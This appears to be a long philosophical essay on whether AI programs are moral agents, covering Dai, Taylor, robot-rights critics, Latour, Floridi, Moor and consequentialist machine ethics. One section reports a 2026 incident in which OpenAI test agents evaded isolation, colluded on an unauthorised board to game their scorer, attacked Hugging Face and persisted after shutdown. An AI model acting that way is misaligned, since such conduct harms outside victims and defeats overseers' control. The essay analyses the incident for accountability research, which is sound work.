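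Dai objects that the mechanistic view gives little guidance on what to build. It treats ethics as a kind of knowledge, so the ideal system would simulate a perfectly ethical person, and no such person exists to copy. It also fails to make the system accountable. List and Pettit set three conditions for moral responsibility:

- The agent faces a choice between options that are morally better or worse.
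- It has the understanding and evidence to judge them.
- It has the control needed to choose between them.

Dai allows that a language model might meet the first two. But it often lacks control over the actions it judges, since writing "action A is better than action B" is not the same as doing A. It does control its own text, but this would make it responsible only for single answers, and many harms come from patterns across thousands of them. Even if people blamed the model, they would have no obvious way to penalize it. Retraining it would require them to decide how it should behave, which was the original question.

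The other view, which Dai calls volitional, comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Taylor distinguishes weak evaluation, which compares the results of actions, from strong evaluation, which also considers what kind of person an action expresses and helps to form. Someone who refuses to run away because she wants to be courageous is evaluating strongly. Taylor also holds that agents have purposes of their own, whereas a computer calculates the payroll only because someone uses it for that. If another user ran the same program to calculate pi, the machine would be calculating pi.

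Dai argues that no AI system is an agent by this standard, because it has no desire to become a particular kind of being and producing an answer does not change its weights. She considers a possible counterexample in Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model assesses its own answers against written principles. This might resemble strong evaluation, but people wrote the principles, so the purpose is still theirs.

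Neither view yields an AI system that can answer for its conduct, so Dai proposes looking at the people who make and use AI. She suggests judging a system by the standards of a particular job, as people judge a doctor for malpractice without first assessing her whole character. Her main proposal is to treat AI as the outcome of a political process. When developers train a model on people's preferences, they turn many individual choices into a general rule that none of those people chose. Voters who lose an election can still accept the result because they accepted the procedure. Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that this acceptance requires active participation and a renewed commitment to the collective decision, and David Estlund holds that the procedure must also be likely to produce acceptable decisions.

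Rotterdam's system did badly on both counts. People cannot commit to a procedure when they do not know whether the city has used it on them, and one expert who reviewed the model's performance called it "essentially random guessing". Participation also has limits. People on welfare are a minority, and a majority might vote for the home visits after a fair debate. Anyone who thinks the visits would still be wrong needs a norm that does not come from the vote.

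Dai's argument about control is weaker for AI agents than for the chatbots she had in mind. The hospital agent in the earlier example can file a false report, not just write that one would be best. The lack of an effective penalty is a better reason to look elsewhere for accountability. List and Pettit devised their conditions partly for organised groups, and the city of Rotterdam meets them. It had a moral choice and the means to check the model for bias, and it could have stopped earlier.

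The volitional argument depends on where a purpose has to come from. Children get many of their values from their parents, but nobody concludes that those values belong only to the parents. Taylor could answer that a grown child keeps her purposes whatever her parents now want, while the payroll machine's purpose changes with its user. That would exclude the payroll machine, but perhaps not a program that kept pursuing a goal after its users changed their minds. Dai also concedes that nobody can show by observation that strong evaluation is absent, so it is hard to be certain that no program will ever have it.

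### The case against robot rights

Many people in this camp go further and reject any talk of rights for machines. Birhane and van Dijk argue that robots are not the kind of thing that can have or be denied rights. They draw on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, and hold that a human being is a living body that makes sense of the world through its skills and its relations with others. In their view, technology extends this life, as a cane extends a blind person's reach, but has no life of its own. They therefore also reject Joanna Bryson's suggestion that robots should be slaves, since only a being that can be dehumanised can be a slave.

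They also worry about the debate's effects on people. In 2019 a delivery robot blocked a kerb ramp and left Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, stuck in the road. They write that discussing the robot's right to use the pavement is "like protecting the gun instead of the victim". And if people hold machines responsible, the companies that build and deploy them may avoid blame.

The legal form of this argument compares robots with companies. EJIL:Talk!'s *Robots and Human Rights* describes an opposing argument from coherence, that if courts grant human rights protection to corporations, they should also grant it to robots. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) accept the comparison but use it to argue against robot rights. They argue that corporate rights have mainly helped capital weaken the rights of workers, consumers and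 voters, and that robot rights would likewise shield the makers of harmful systems. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) also connects robot rights with corporate personhood.

This is a serious objection to making robots legal persons, but it does not show that nobody could owe them anything, since a moral patient need not be a moral agent. The kerb ramp example does not show this either, because a human courier who blocked the ramp would have rights and would still have to move. That leaves Birhane and van Dijk's claim that only living bodies can have interests. They defend it as a philosophical position, and people who think the right physical organisation is enough for a mind will not accept it.

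Mühlhoff offers a different defence of putting humans first, which he calls "critical anthropocentrism". Ethical argument is pointless unless it reaches someone who can question their own views and take responsibility, and he thinks only humans can do this. This is a good reason to address ethics to humans, but a being's interests can count even if it cannot follow an ethical argument, as babies' interests do.

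A more modest argument concerns priorities. Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026), in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, accept that the moral status of machines is a legitimate topic, but argue that it draws attention away from documented harm to people. They compared publications on the two subjects:

| | Robot rights and moral status | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Unique grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
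| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |

Per publication, work on bias had about three times as many grants and seven times as many policy documents as work on possible harm to machines. Karthikeyan and Boudourides see a "blind spot" in the similar numbers of publications on the two subjects, since only one concerns proven harm. The grant and policy figures seem to count against this, because funders and governments already favour work on bias by a wide margin. They also concede that the counts do not show one subject displacing the other. Their case for giving bias priority rests on the moral claim that known harms to people should come before uncertain harms to machines. One could accept that claim and still give the machines some thought.

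### Machines as actors in a network

Sociological accounts can include machines. The French sociologist Bruno Latour helped develop actor-network theory, which treats anything that affects what happens as an actor. One of his examples is a speed bump, which slows drivers much as a police officer would. In Rotterdam, the ranked list of names would count as an actor alongside the caseworkers and Accenture, because investigators would have gone to different homes if the list had been different.

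Writers who take this approach disagree about how much of Latour's theory to accept. Karthikeyan and Boudourides use it to argue that ethicists should not judge a machine apart from the institutions around it. Birhane and van Dijk reject his equal treatment of people and objects because they think technology supports human life without being a partner in it. Dai notes that the theory may complicate her position but sets it aside because her subject is moral decision-making.

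She has a point, because something can act in Latour's sense without having a goal or understanding anything. A speed bump acts in this sense, and so does a program that plans a false report to a supplier. The theory can include both in a description of events, but it does not explain what difference the planning makes or whether the program could have interests of its own.

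## The charge that both approaches overlook the program

Some critics of the technical and sociological approaches think that neither can explain what sets a program that plans apart from a speed bump. Their argument is roughly:

- Some programs choose means, adapt to what they find and affect others in ways that no person chose.
- An ethics that studies only the properties of code, or only the effects on humans, has no account of that conduct.
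- The ethics of AI needs such an account, so an ethics of that kind is incomplete.

Rotterdam's fraud model offers little support for this charge, because the model produced a number and people did everything else. The hospital agent from the earlier example supports it better. Suppose the agent files its false report, and the supplier's AI agent detects this and moves the hospital to the back of the queue, without anyone at either organisation choosing these steps. An audit would count one dishonest report, and a study of who holds power in the hospital might miss the exchange between the two programs.

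Critics sometimes add that both approaches leave out the program's own interests. This separate complaint concerns programs as moral patients, and it depends on whether programs can have welfare.

The argument also relies heavily on the word "only". It succeeds against an ethics that leaves out how programs behave, but it does not show that anyone practises such an ethics.

### How the field's focus changed

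The recent history of the subject makes the charge look plausible at first. Symons reviews Matthew Liao's collection *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), much of which came from a conference in 2016. Its seventeen essays are in four parts, only one of which deals with the near future. The other three cover building ethics into machines, superintelligence, and whether AI systems are conscious or have moral status. Since then, researchers have turned to technical solutions, paid more attention to the social effects of existing systems, and speculated less about far more advanced machines.

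Symons does not conclude from this that the field once studied programs as agents and then stopped, though a supporter of the charge could. He thinks the book's most serious weakness is that it says too little about how AI has already changed society, and he lists growing attention to the agency of AI systems among the recent changes.

Symons also discusses Peter Railton's proposal that AI systems should learn morality as children do, by watching how the members of a community behave and adjusting to their responses. He points out that somebody has to choose the community. A developer who lets a model learn about race from 4chan has made a moral decision. He adds that mature moral judgement includes the ability to criticise one's community, whereas machine learning tends to produce systems that stay close to the consensus. On this view, a program's conduct is a proper subject for ethics,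 but studying it raises questions about the people who trained it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skills, with some of their usual safeguards relaxed. It later let two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine what had happened.

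*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and one agent sent the others hundreds of assignments. Together they tried to fool the program that would score their work. The attack grew out of this effort, and around 700 agents took part, apparently to learn more about how the scoring worked.

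The attack was unnecessary, because the agents already had answers that would have passed. But they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not set up such a check. The explanation therefore has to include what the agents believed and what they were trying to achieve, since the way the test actually worked does not explain the attack. This is close to List and Pettit's definition of an agent, which Dai calls mechanistic.

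Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began soon joined it. They recognised that the activity was outside their task and unethical, but they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Others ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would be useful to the rest. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), one agent wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to such an experiment. This case is awkward for Railton's proposal because the agents did adjust to the responses of a community, but that community was engaged in cheating.

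The evidence has several weaknesses. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry and let the researchers in for only a few days. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the researchers relied on an AI model to read most of them, and Wijk described its analysis as "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The agents' reasons come from their chains of thought, the text a model produces while working on a problem, and the reasons a model writes there may not be what caused its behaviour. Words such as "believed" and "recognised" therefore summarise what the agents did and wrote, and leave open whether they had minds.

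### Whether the agents were moral agents

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), define an agent by three features:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its own state without an outside stimulus.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Whether a system has these features depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of things an observer chooses to record. One of their examples is a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. Someone who watches a single game sees the machine follow fixed rules, while someone who watches a tournament sees it improve. Someone who reads its instructions sees fixed rules again, because the learning procedure never changes.

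At the level of messages and actions, the OpenAI agents had all three features. They affected other computers and one another, kept working without anyone approving each step, and changed their methods when another agent posted something useful. An observer who recorded only the model's weights would see no adaptation, because the weights normally stay fixed while a language model runs. Floridi and Sanders would say that the appropriate level depends on the purpose of the inquiry, and someone who wants to know how the attack happened needs the level of messages and actions.

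Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mind. By this standard, the OpenAI agents were moral agents that acted badly. But Floridi and Sanders distinguish accountability, which means being the source of a wrong, from responsibility, which makes blame appropriate. An artificial agent can be accountable without being responsible, and the right response is to modify, disconnect or delete it.

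This is a very low standard for moral agency. A spam filter that learns from its user's corrections and then deletes an urgent message from a hospital would also be a moral agent that acted badly. Calling the filter that seems to add nothing to calling it faulty. Floridi and Sanders could reply that their vocabulary is useful because it lets people discuss harm by machines without first settling whether machines have minds.

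James Moor, in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006), distinguishes four kinds of ethical machine:

- Ethical-impact agents affect people for better or worse. The robots that replaced child camel jockeys in Qatar are an example.
- Implicit ethical agents behave acceptably because their designers made them safe or reliable, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount.
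- Explicit ethical agents represent ethical considerations and act on them.
- Full ethical agents make and justify ethical judgements as an adult human does, with consciousness, intentions and free will.

The OpenAI agents had an ethical impact. OpenAI normally also tries to make its models implicit ethical agents, with safeguards that stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, but it had weakened these for the test. It is harder to assess whether the agents were explicit ethical agents. In their written reasoning, the agents classed the attack as unethical, so in some sense they represented an ethical consideration, but most of them took part anyway. Moor's scheme has no obvious place for such a machine, because it sorts machines by how they manage to behave ethically. A person who does something she knows to be wrong is usually more blameworthy than one who does not know. But it is unclear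 whether an agent that writes "unethical" has made a judgement or only repeated a common way of describing such acts.

Deborah Johnson, in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), accepts that computers do things that harm or help others. She denies that they have the mental states, above all the intention to act, that would make their behaviour an action. But she also rejects the idea, common among Roberts and Zarrin's customer-centric participants, that computers are neutral tools. She calls a computer system a moral entity because it carries the intentions of its designers and users, and she argues that people should judge it morally together with them.

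Her account fits the agents' goal, since OpenAI set them to get a high score. It fits the means less well, because neither the designers nor the users intended an attack on another company. Johnson could reply that an unintended result of a design is still a result of that design, as when a car's brakes fail. But the agents looked for ways round the engineers' precautions, which a faulty brake does not do. Someone who wanted to prevent another attack would have to study how agents find these ways round, whether or not the agents have intentions of their own.

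The charge requires only that programs select means that no person selected, and the attack is good evidence that some do. Programs need not be moral agents in Johnson's or Moor's full sense for the charge to hold, let alone have purposes of the kind Taylor describes.

### Who should answer for the attack

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, reject this way of describing the incident. They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions and do not reflect any intent, knowledge or agency in the machine. They point to a series of decisions at OpenAI over 64 days:

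- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. It did not shut anything down.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, another alert revealed that an internal system had been under an intruder's control at administrator level. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the evaluation on 7 July.
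- From 10 to 13 July, the agents attacked Hugging Face.
- On 20 July, OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. It shut down the research models on 23 July and found a last copy still running on 29 July.

If OpenAI had stopped the work for good after any of the first three warnings, the attack would probably not have happened. This is a strong case against the company, and the sociological approach is good at making such cases.

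An account of OpenAI's decisions can be compatible with an account of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's decisions explain why the agents had the opportunity to attack, but given the same decisions, the agents could have spent the week failing at their tasks. The agents' reasoning explains what they did with the opportunity, but not why nobody stopped them. The first account suggests requiring staff to halt an evaluation after a serious alert. The second suggests training agents to stop when they recognise that an activity is unethical, which would help if the monitoring tool missed something.

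But Nguyen and colleagues are right that the agents and the company can compete for investigators' attention. As its agreement with OpenAI required, METR did not examine how effective the company's safeguards or the company's own investigation were. The most detailed account of the agents therefore contains little about the managers. That is a good reason to investigate the company separately, but not to ignore the agents.

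The main objection to the charge is that talk of machine agency helps companies escape blame, as could happen in a negligence case. In *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (Khaleej Times, 2026), the law professor Matthew Tokson explains that a court might have to decide whether a company was careless or the accident was unforeseeable. A company that describes its agents as "rogue" makes the accident sound harder to foresee.

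The reply is that the objection confuses causal agency, moral agency and liability. A program has causal agency if its selection of means helped to bring about the harm, and moral agency if it can do wrong or deserve blame. Liability concerns who has to pay or face punishment. The law on wild animals already separates these. If a tiger escapes and bites someone, the tiger caused the injury and nobody thinks it morally guilty, but the keeper has to pay even if he took reasonable care. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, proposes a similar rule for companies that build the most advanced AI. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not avoid liability by showing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly.

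Evidence about agents can also help victims under the existing rules. In May 2026, two months before the attack, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by breaking out of test environments. OpenAI was one of the companies that supplied models and information for the report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, which makes it harder for the company to argue that nobody could have expected such behaviour. A public interest law group that is suing the company says that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The group evidently sees no conflict between treating agents as having conduct and holding the company responsible.

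Still, the three are not fully independent, because a legal rule can link one to another. An employer is liable for an employee's wrongdoing at work, even if the employer was not careless. Weil explains that this rule does not currently apply to AI agents, because they have no legal duties to breach. If the law gave them such duties, a company would be liable when its agent misbehaved while carrying out an assigned task, but probably not when the agent pursued a goal it had picked up in training that the developers never intended. He compares the company to a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm at the door but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival.

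Weil puts the attack in the first category, because the models were pursuing the high score that OpenAI had told them to get. But he wrote before METR's report, which found that the agents were also trying to help their peers, though nobody had assigned them to do so. OpenAI's lawyers could use this to argue that the agents had acted outside their assigned work. That objection has force under a rule of this kind, since the company has to pay less the more independent the machine appears. Denying the facts about the agents would make the next attack harder to prevent, so the better response is to choose a different rule, such as the one for wild animals.

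There may also be cases with no company to hold liable. Lopez (2026) argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that corporate liability does not cover agents with no owner. The people who released such an agent might still be at fault, but if nobody could find them, an ethics concerned only with companies would have little to offer the agent's victims.

### What surveys of the field measured

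The charge is also a claim about what researchers have neglected. Andrea Owe and Seth Baum, in *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), counted how much work on AI gave any attention to nonhumans, including animals and AI systems themselves:

| Sample | Number examined | No attention to nonhumans |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of ethical principles | 84 | 76 (90%) |
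| Projects to develop general AI | 45 | 40 (89%) |
| Chapters of a handbook | 44 | 38 (86%) |
| Chapters of another book | 17 | 13 (76%) |

These figures show that the field was largely anthropocentric, meaning that it valued only humans for their own sake. But they measure attention to nonhumans as moral patients, so they are weak evidence of how much attention the field paid to programs as agents. Principles that forbid AI agents to deceive people govern what programs do, yet they would count as ignoring nonhumans. A chapter on how AI affects farm animals would count as paying attention to nonhumans, though it might not discuss what programs do at all. Owe and Baum found that the main exception to this anthropocentrism was research on the moral status of AI, so ethicists had neglected the interests of programs less than those of other nonhumans.

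Two later studies examine the division between AI safety, which is mainly about keeping capable systems under control, and AI ethics in a narrower sense, which is mainly about fairness, accountability and present harms. This division is relevant to the charge because people who read only the ethics literature could conclude that nobody studies the conduct of agents, although safety researchers do.

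In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keyword lists and a language model to select 6,442 relevant ones. They classed the 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords as safety, the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and the other 609 as mixed. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, they found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorships stayed within one group.

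That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because 51 per cent of these authors were themselves mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' were with their own group. On these percentages, for every 100 collaborations between the groups there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

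(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1 per cent

The total comes out right only if mixed authors, who work on both subjects, have no separate category. The calculation therefore seems either to leave them out or to assign each of them to one side, and both choices hide the overlap. Another result suggests a real but smaller gap. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were random.

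Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, all from before mid-July 2025. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it integrated the two. Papers that scored below 3 on both counted as "disengaged", and 95.4 per cent of all the papers fell into this group. Of the other 163, 72 mentioned both fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them and 32 attacked the other field.

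Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scoring does not measure refusal. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never mention the other field, and many of them may be about something else. A paper on how to audit hiring software has little need to discuss whether agents resist being shut down. The scores are also uncertain. When the researchers checked 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent check.

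None of these surveys measures how much research examines the conduct of programs, or how much of that research judges the conduct by moral standards, but they do give some indirect evidence. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "loss of control" and "shutdown problem". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh observe that safety researchers tend to study the harm that agents do when they act autonomously or deal with one another, while ethics researchers are more interested in what happens when people interact with agents. So some researchers do study the program as an agent, though plausibly many ethicists rarely meet them. The behaviour of agents in groups is particularly neglected. Only six of the 163 papers that engaged with the other field discussed whether systems that are safe individually might be unsafe together, and a year later 1,200 agents were exchanging messages on an unauthorised board.

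Work on agents since 2025 has weakened the charge further. METR now wants AI companies to log incidents systematically, and to investigate the "motives" behind the worst ones and how training produced those motives. The technical approach also applies to the attack. Weil notes that it violated OpenAI's model specification, the document that sets out how its models should behave, so an engineer could identify it as a failure to meet a stated requirement.

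But METR's report describes what the agents did and why, not what they ought to have done. The agent that refused to take part could have only refused, or it could also have tried to warn someone at OpenAI or persuade the other agents to stop. A warning might have prevented the attack, but an agent that often interferes with other agents on its own judgement could be dangerous too. The charge is strongest here, because even a detailed record of agents' behaviour does not settle which of these an agent should do.

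### Doing ethics before the technology arrives

Some of the programs the charge concerns do not exist yet, and ethicists have a poor record of predicting technology. Seth Lazar discusses this in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on "anticipatory ethics", the attempt to identify a technology's ethical problems early enough to change how people build it. Critics complain that such work repeats the industry's claims about how powerful AI will be and takes attention from present harms. They also accuse it of technological determinism, the assumption that a technology's properties are enough to predict its effects. Lazar agrees that this assumption has misled people, such as those who predicted that AI-generated content would by itself destroy democratic institutions.

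Lazar's solution is to stay within a "technological horizon", the possible futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know of present systems and institutions. Within this horizon, ethicists look for features of a system that would make good or bad outcomes more likely, and do not need to predict what will happen. For example, AI agents might remain too unreliable for most work, match a competent computer user, or become better than people at everything. Lazar thinks ethicists can examine what each would mean for society without deciding which is most likely.

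He argues that the method has already worked. Researchers showed early on that machine learning could discriminate against minorities, and in his view this is why it has done less damage than they feared. This is hard to test, because the fears may have been exaggerated. The warnings also did not reach everyone. Rotterdam began using its fraud model in 2017, a year after ProPublica's report on COMPAS.

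The attack on Hugging Face shows both the use and the limits of the method. In 2025, a researcher could have asked what might happen if agents with impossible tasks could contact one another and tended to help their peers, even though nobody could have predicted that agents would attack that particular company to learn about a scoring program. The answer might have persuaded OpenAI to check the tasks and separate the agents properly. It would not have settled whether to run the test with weaker safeguards, which let OpenAI learn what its agents could do but exposed other people to the risk. To decide that, someone has to compare the value of the knowledge with the possible harm to outsiders, and judge whether it is acceptable to impose that risk on people who never agreed to it.

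## The case for a consequentialist foundation

Consequentialists think they can supply what the technical and sociological approaches lack, a standard for weighing harms. Five arguments support this view, some about what people should do with AI and others about what goal a designer should give a machine. An argument can succeed on one of these questions and fail on the other.

### Counting every being that can suffer

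Suppose a self-driving car on Christmas Island reaches a road that thousands of crabs are crossing on their yearly migration. If the car's designers followed a guideline about benefiting humanity, somebody would have to add a clause about animals. An ethics of impartial concern for welfare needs no such clause, because what matters is whether crabs can suffer. The general argument is:

- A harm or benefit matters equally, whoever receives it.
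- Any being that can fare well or badly can receive harms and benefits.
- Impartial concern for welfare therefore covers all such beings, including animals, and programs too if they can fare well or badly.

The philosopher Peter Singer has long argued on behalf of animals from a principle he calls the equal consideration of similar interests. If a cut hurts a pig about as much as it would hurt a person, the two pains count equally. The two lives may still differ in value, since the person may have interests that the pig lacks, such as plans for the next ten years. The principle also applies when nobody is sure which beings can suffer. If a car would crush 200 crabs, and there is a 5 per cent chance that crabs feel pain, the expected number of suffering animals is ten.

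Caspar Oesterheld goes further in *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism*, where he objects to any sharp line between beings that count and beings that do not. He cut this essay from his paper *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) to save space and put it on the website Reducing Suffering. Suppose a being must score 50 on some measure of complexity to count. Creatures that score 49 and 51 are almost alike, yet only one of them counts, while creatures that score 51 and 100 are very different and count the same. Oesterheld prefers a continuous scale, on which people have stronger preferences than mice, mice have stronger preferences than bacteria, and even inanimate objects have something faintly like a preference.

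The scale may not be the only way to avoid an arbitrary line. The capacity to suffer might begin at a particular level of complexity, just as water warms gradually but boils at a particular temperature. The scale also gives weight to things that hardly anyone cares about. If a thermostat counts a millionth as much as a person, a hundred million thermostats count as much as a hundred people.

A more serious objection to the whole argument is that its wide scope comes from impartiality, which consequentialists can reject and their opponents can accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes an egoistic version, in which the right act is the one with the best consequences for the person doing it. Such an egoist could ignore the crabs. Among opponents of consequentialism, Tom Regan defended animals by appeal to their rights, and Christine Korsgaard has argued from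 Kant's ethics that people have duties to them.

So the argument is a good reason to reject an ethics of AI that counts only humans, but it does not show that people should protect other beings by adding up welfare, or which programs, if any, can fare well or badly. Counting other beings may also be bad for humans if some programs are super-beneficiaries, which get far more welfare than people from the same resources. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, however, that most non-utilitarian views face this problem too.

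### One scale for conflicting principles

Imagine that a hospital is deciding whether to record everything its AI agent does. The records would prevent two serious medical errors a year, but there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the private details of all 10,000 patients will leak. Safety favours recording and privacy counts against it. Someone with a single scale can go further. The expected number of leaked files is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 a year, so recording is worthwhile if preventing one error matters more than preventing 50 leaks. This suggests an argument:

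- Moral principles conflict, and somebody still has to decide what an AI system will do.
- To decide without being arbitrary, they need a common measure of what is at stake.
- Consequentialism provides one, and a list of principles does not.
- Consequentialism is therefore the better foundation.

In *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, Della Foresta (2020) makes a similar argument against Thomas Powers's proposal to derive a machine's rules from Kant's ethics. The machine would test each rule by whether everyone could consistently follow it. Della Foresta objects that when two acceptable rules conflict, the machine has no way to decide which comes first. It could stop and call for help, but this may be disastrous if it is driving a car.

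Ranking the rules by priority does not always help. The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let a human come to harm. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a police robot that sees a hitman aim a gun at a victim. Shooting the hitman would break the first law, and doing nothing probably would too.

Hibbard's solution is to give each possible outcome a number. His numbers amount to 0.8 for an unharmed victim plus 0.2 for an unharmed hitman. Each person's amount is halved if they are wounded and zero if they die. The robot then chooses the act with the higher expected value. The last row below uses Hibbard's probabilities but gives the two people equal weight.

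| | Robot shoots | Robot does not shoot |
|---|---|---|
| Victim unharmed / wounded / dead | 89% / 3% / 8% | 10% / 20% / 70% |
| Hitman unharmed / wounded / dead | 10% / 20% / 70% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| Expected value, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.764 | 0.360 |
| Expected value, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.553 | 0.600 |

If the hitman and the victim have equal weight, the robot lets the hitman fire. A utilitarian could avoid this result by adding the hitman's future victims to the calculation. Hibbard instead gives the victim four times the hitman's weight, presumably because the hitman is the aggressor. That is a judgement about what people deserve, and it does not follow from using a single scale.

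The same difficulty arises when the scale measures preferences. Suppose one policy gives Ana 3 units of satisfaction and Ben none, and another gives Ben 2 units and Ana none. The first policy has the higher total, 3 to 2. But the size of a unit is a convention, so doubling all of Ben's numbers would describe his preferences equally well. The second policy would then have the higher total, 4 to 3. Oesterheld acknowledges that his formal version of preference utilitarianism does not solve this problem.

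A defender of several principles can also argue that a decision between them need not be arbitrary just because they lack a common measure. Doctors weigh a patient's wishes against her health every day, and they can give reasons for their decisions without measuring both in the same unit. Others may hold that some rights should not be weighed at all.

The main advantage of a single scale is therefore that it shows how one harm is weighed against another. If the hospital says that one error is as bad as 50 leaks, patients can object to that figure, whereas a promise to "balance safety and privacy" gives them nothing definite to object to. But the theory does not provide the figure, so two consequentialists with the same facts could still disagree about the records.

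### An ethics that machines can compute

Della Foresta also thinks that consequentialism suits machines particularly well. His reasoning is roughly:

- A foundation for machine ethics has to be something that a machine can compute, and it has to give consistent verdicts.
- Consequentialism meets both conditions, since the machine only has to rank outcomes impartially and choose the best.
- Kantian rules fail when they conflict, and nobody has shown that machines can learn a consistent ethics from examples or simulated evolution.
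- Consequentialism is therefore the most plausible foundation.

He adds that a machine would do the arithmetic more reliably than people, and more impartially.

His main example has two self-driving cars next to each other on a crowded motorway. Car A carries five people and car B carries one. A third car, with a human driver, swerves towards A, and the two self-driving cars have a moment to choose between three options:

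| Option | People affected | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| S0: A does nothing | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| S1: A brakes or accelerates sharply | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| S2: B drives off the road and A takes its lane | at least 6 | at least 1 |

The cars communicate and choose S2, sacrificing B's passenger. If B's manufacturer had programmed it to always protect its own passenger, the cars could not have chosen S2. Della Foresta concludes that the best results require every car to follow the same impartial ethics.

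The table's figures are minimums, so they do not establish that S2 is best. Suppose that S0 would harm six people, and that B has a one in ten chance of hitting a queue of 60 people when it leaves the road. S2 would then harm 1 + 0.1 × 60 = 7 people on average, which is worse than doing nothing. The table also gives no reason to choose between S0 and S1. Della Foresta calls the case simplistic and expects real machines to use probabilities, but the verdict then depends on estimates that may be very poor when a car has only a moment to make them.

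A consequentialist might not want cars to reason like this, either. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, but few people will buy one that might sacrifice them, a manufacturer could save more lives by selling cars that protect their passengers. Consequentialism would then justify choosing a program that doesn't itself use consequentialist reasoning.

Critics also object that a consequentialist machine would have to know almost everything. Della Foresta replies that it only has to do as well as a human, and that it could use rules of thumb, such as concentrating on its surroundings and giving little weight to the distant future. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens his argument. A car that follows such rules favours whoever is nearby, so it is no longer impartial. A deontologist could also program simple rules just as easily.

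The larger problem is specifying what the machine should maximise. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) describes consequentialism as the most straightforward theory to start computing with, but adds that even maximising total welfare immediately raises philosophical difficulties. Muehlhauser and Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. Formal methods for computing welfare exist, but Oesterheld describes his own as not yet applicable in practice.

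By comparison, checking whether a hospital agent's emergency report matches the ward's log is easy. In his essay for Reducing Suffering, Oesterheld argues that the general distinctions behind deontology, such as the one between killing and letting die, are too vague to formalise. He may be right, but a designer can often use a narrow rule without formalising the whole theory behind it.

The argument works best where outcomes are easy to count and one kind of outcome matters most, as in sending the nearest ambulance. Even there, being easy to compute does not make an ethics correct, since a machine that always chose the first option alphabetically would be easier to build and perfectly consistent.

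### Any consistent ethics as a utility function

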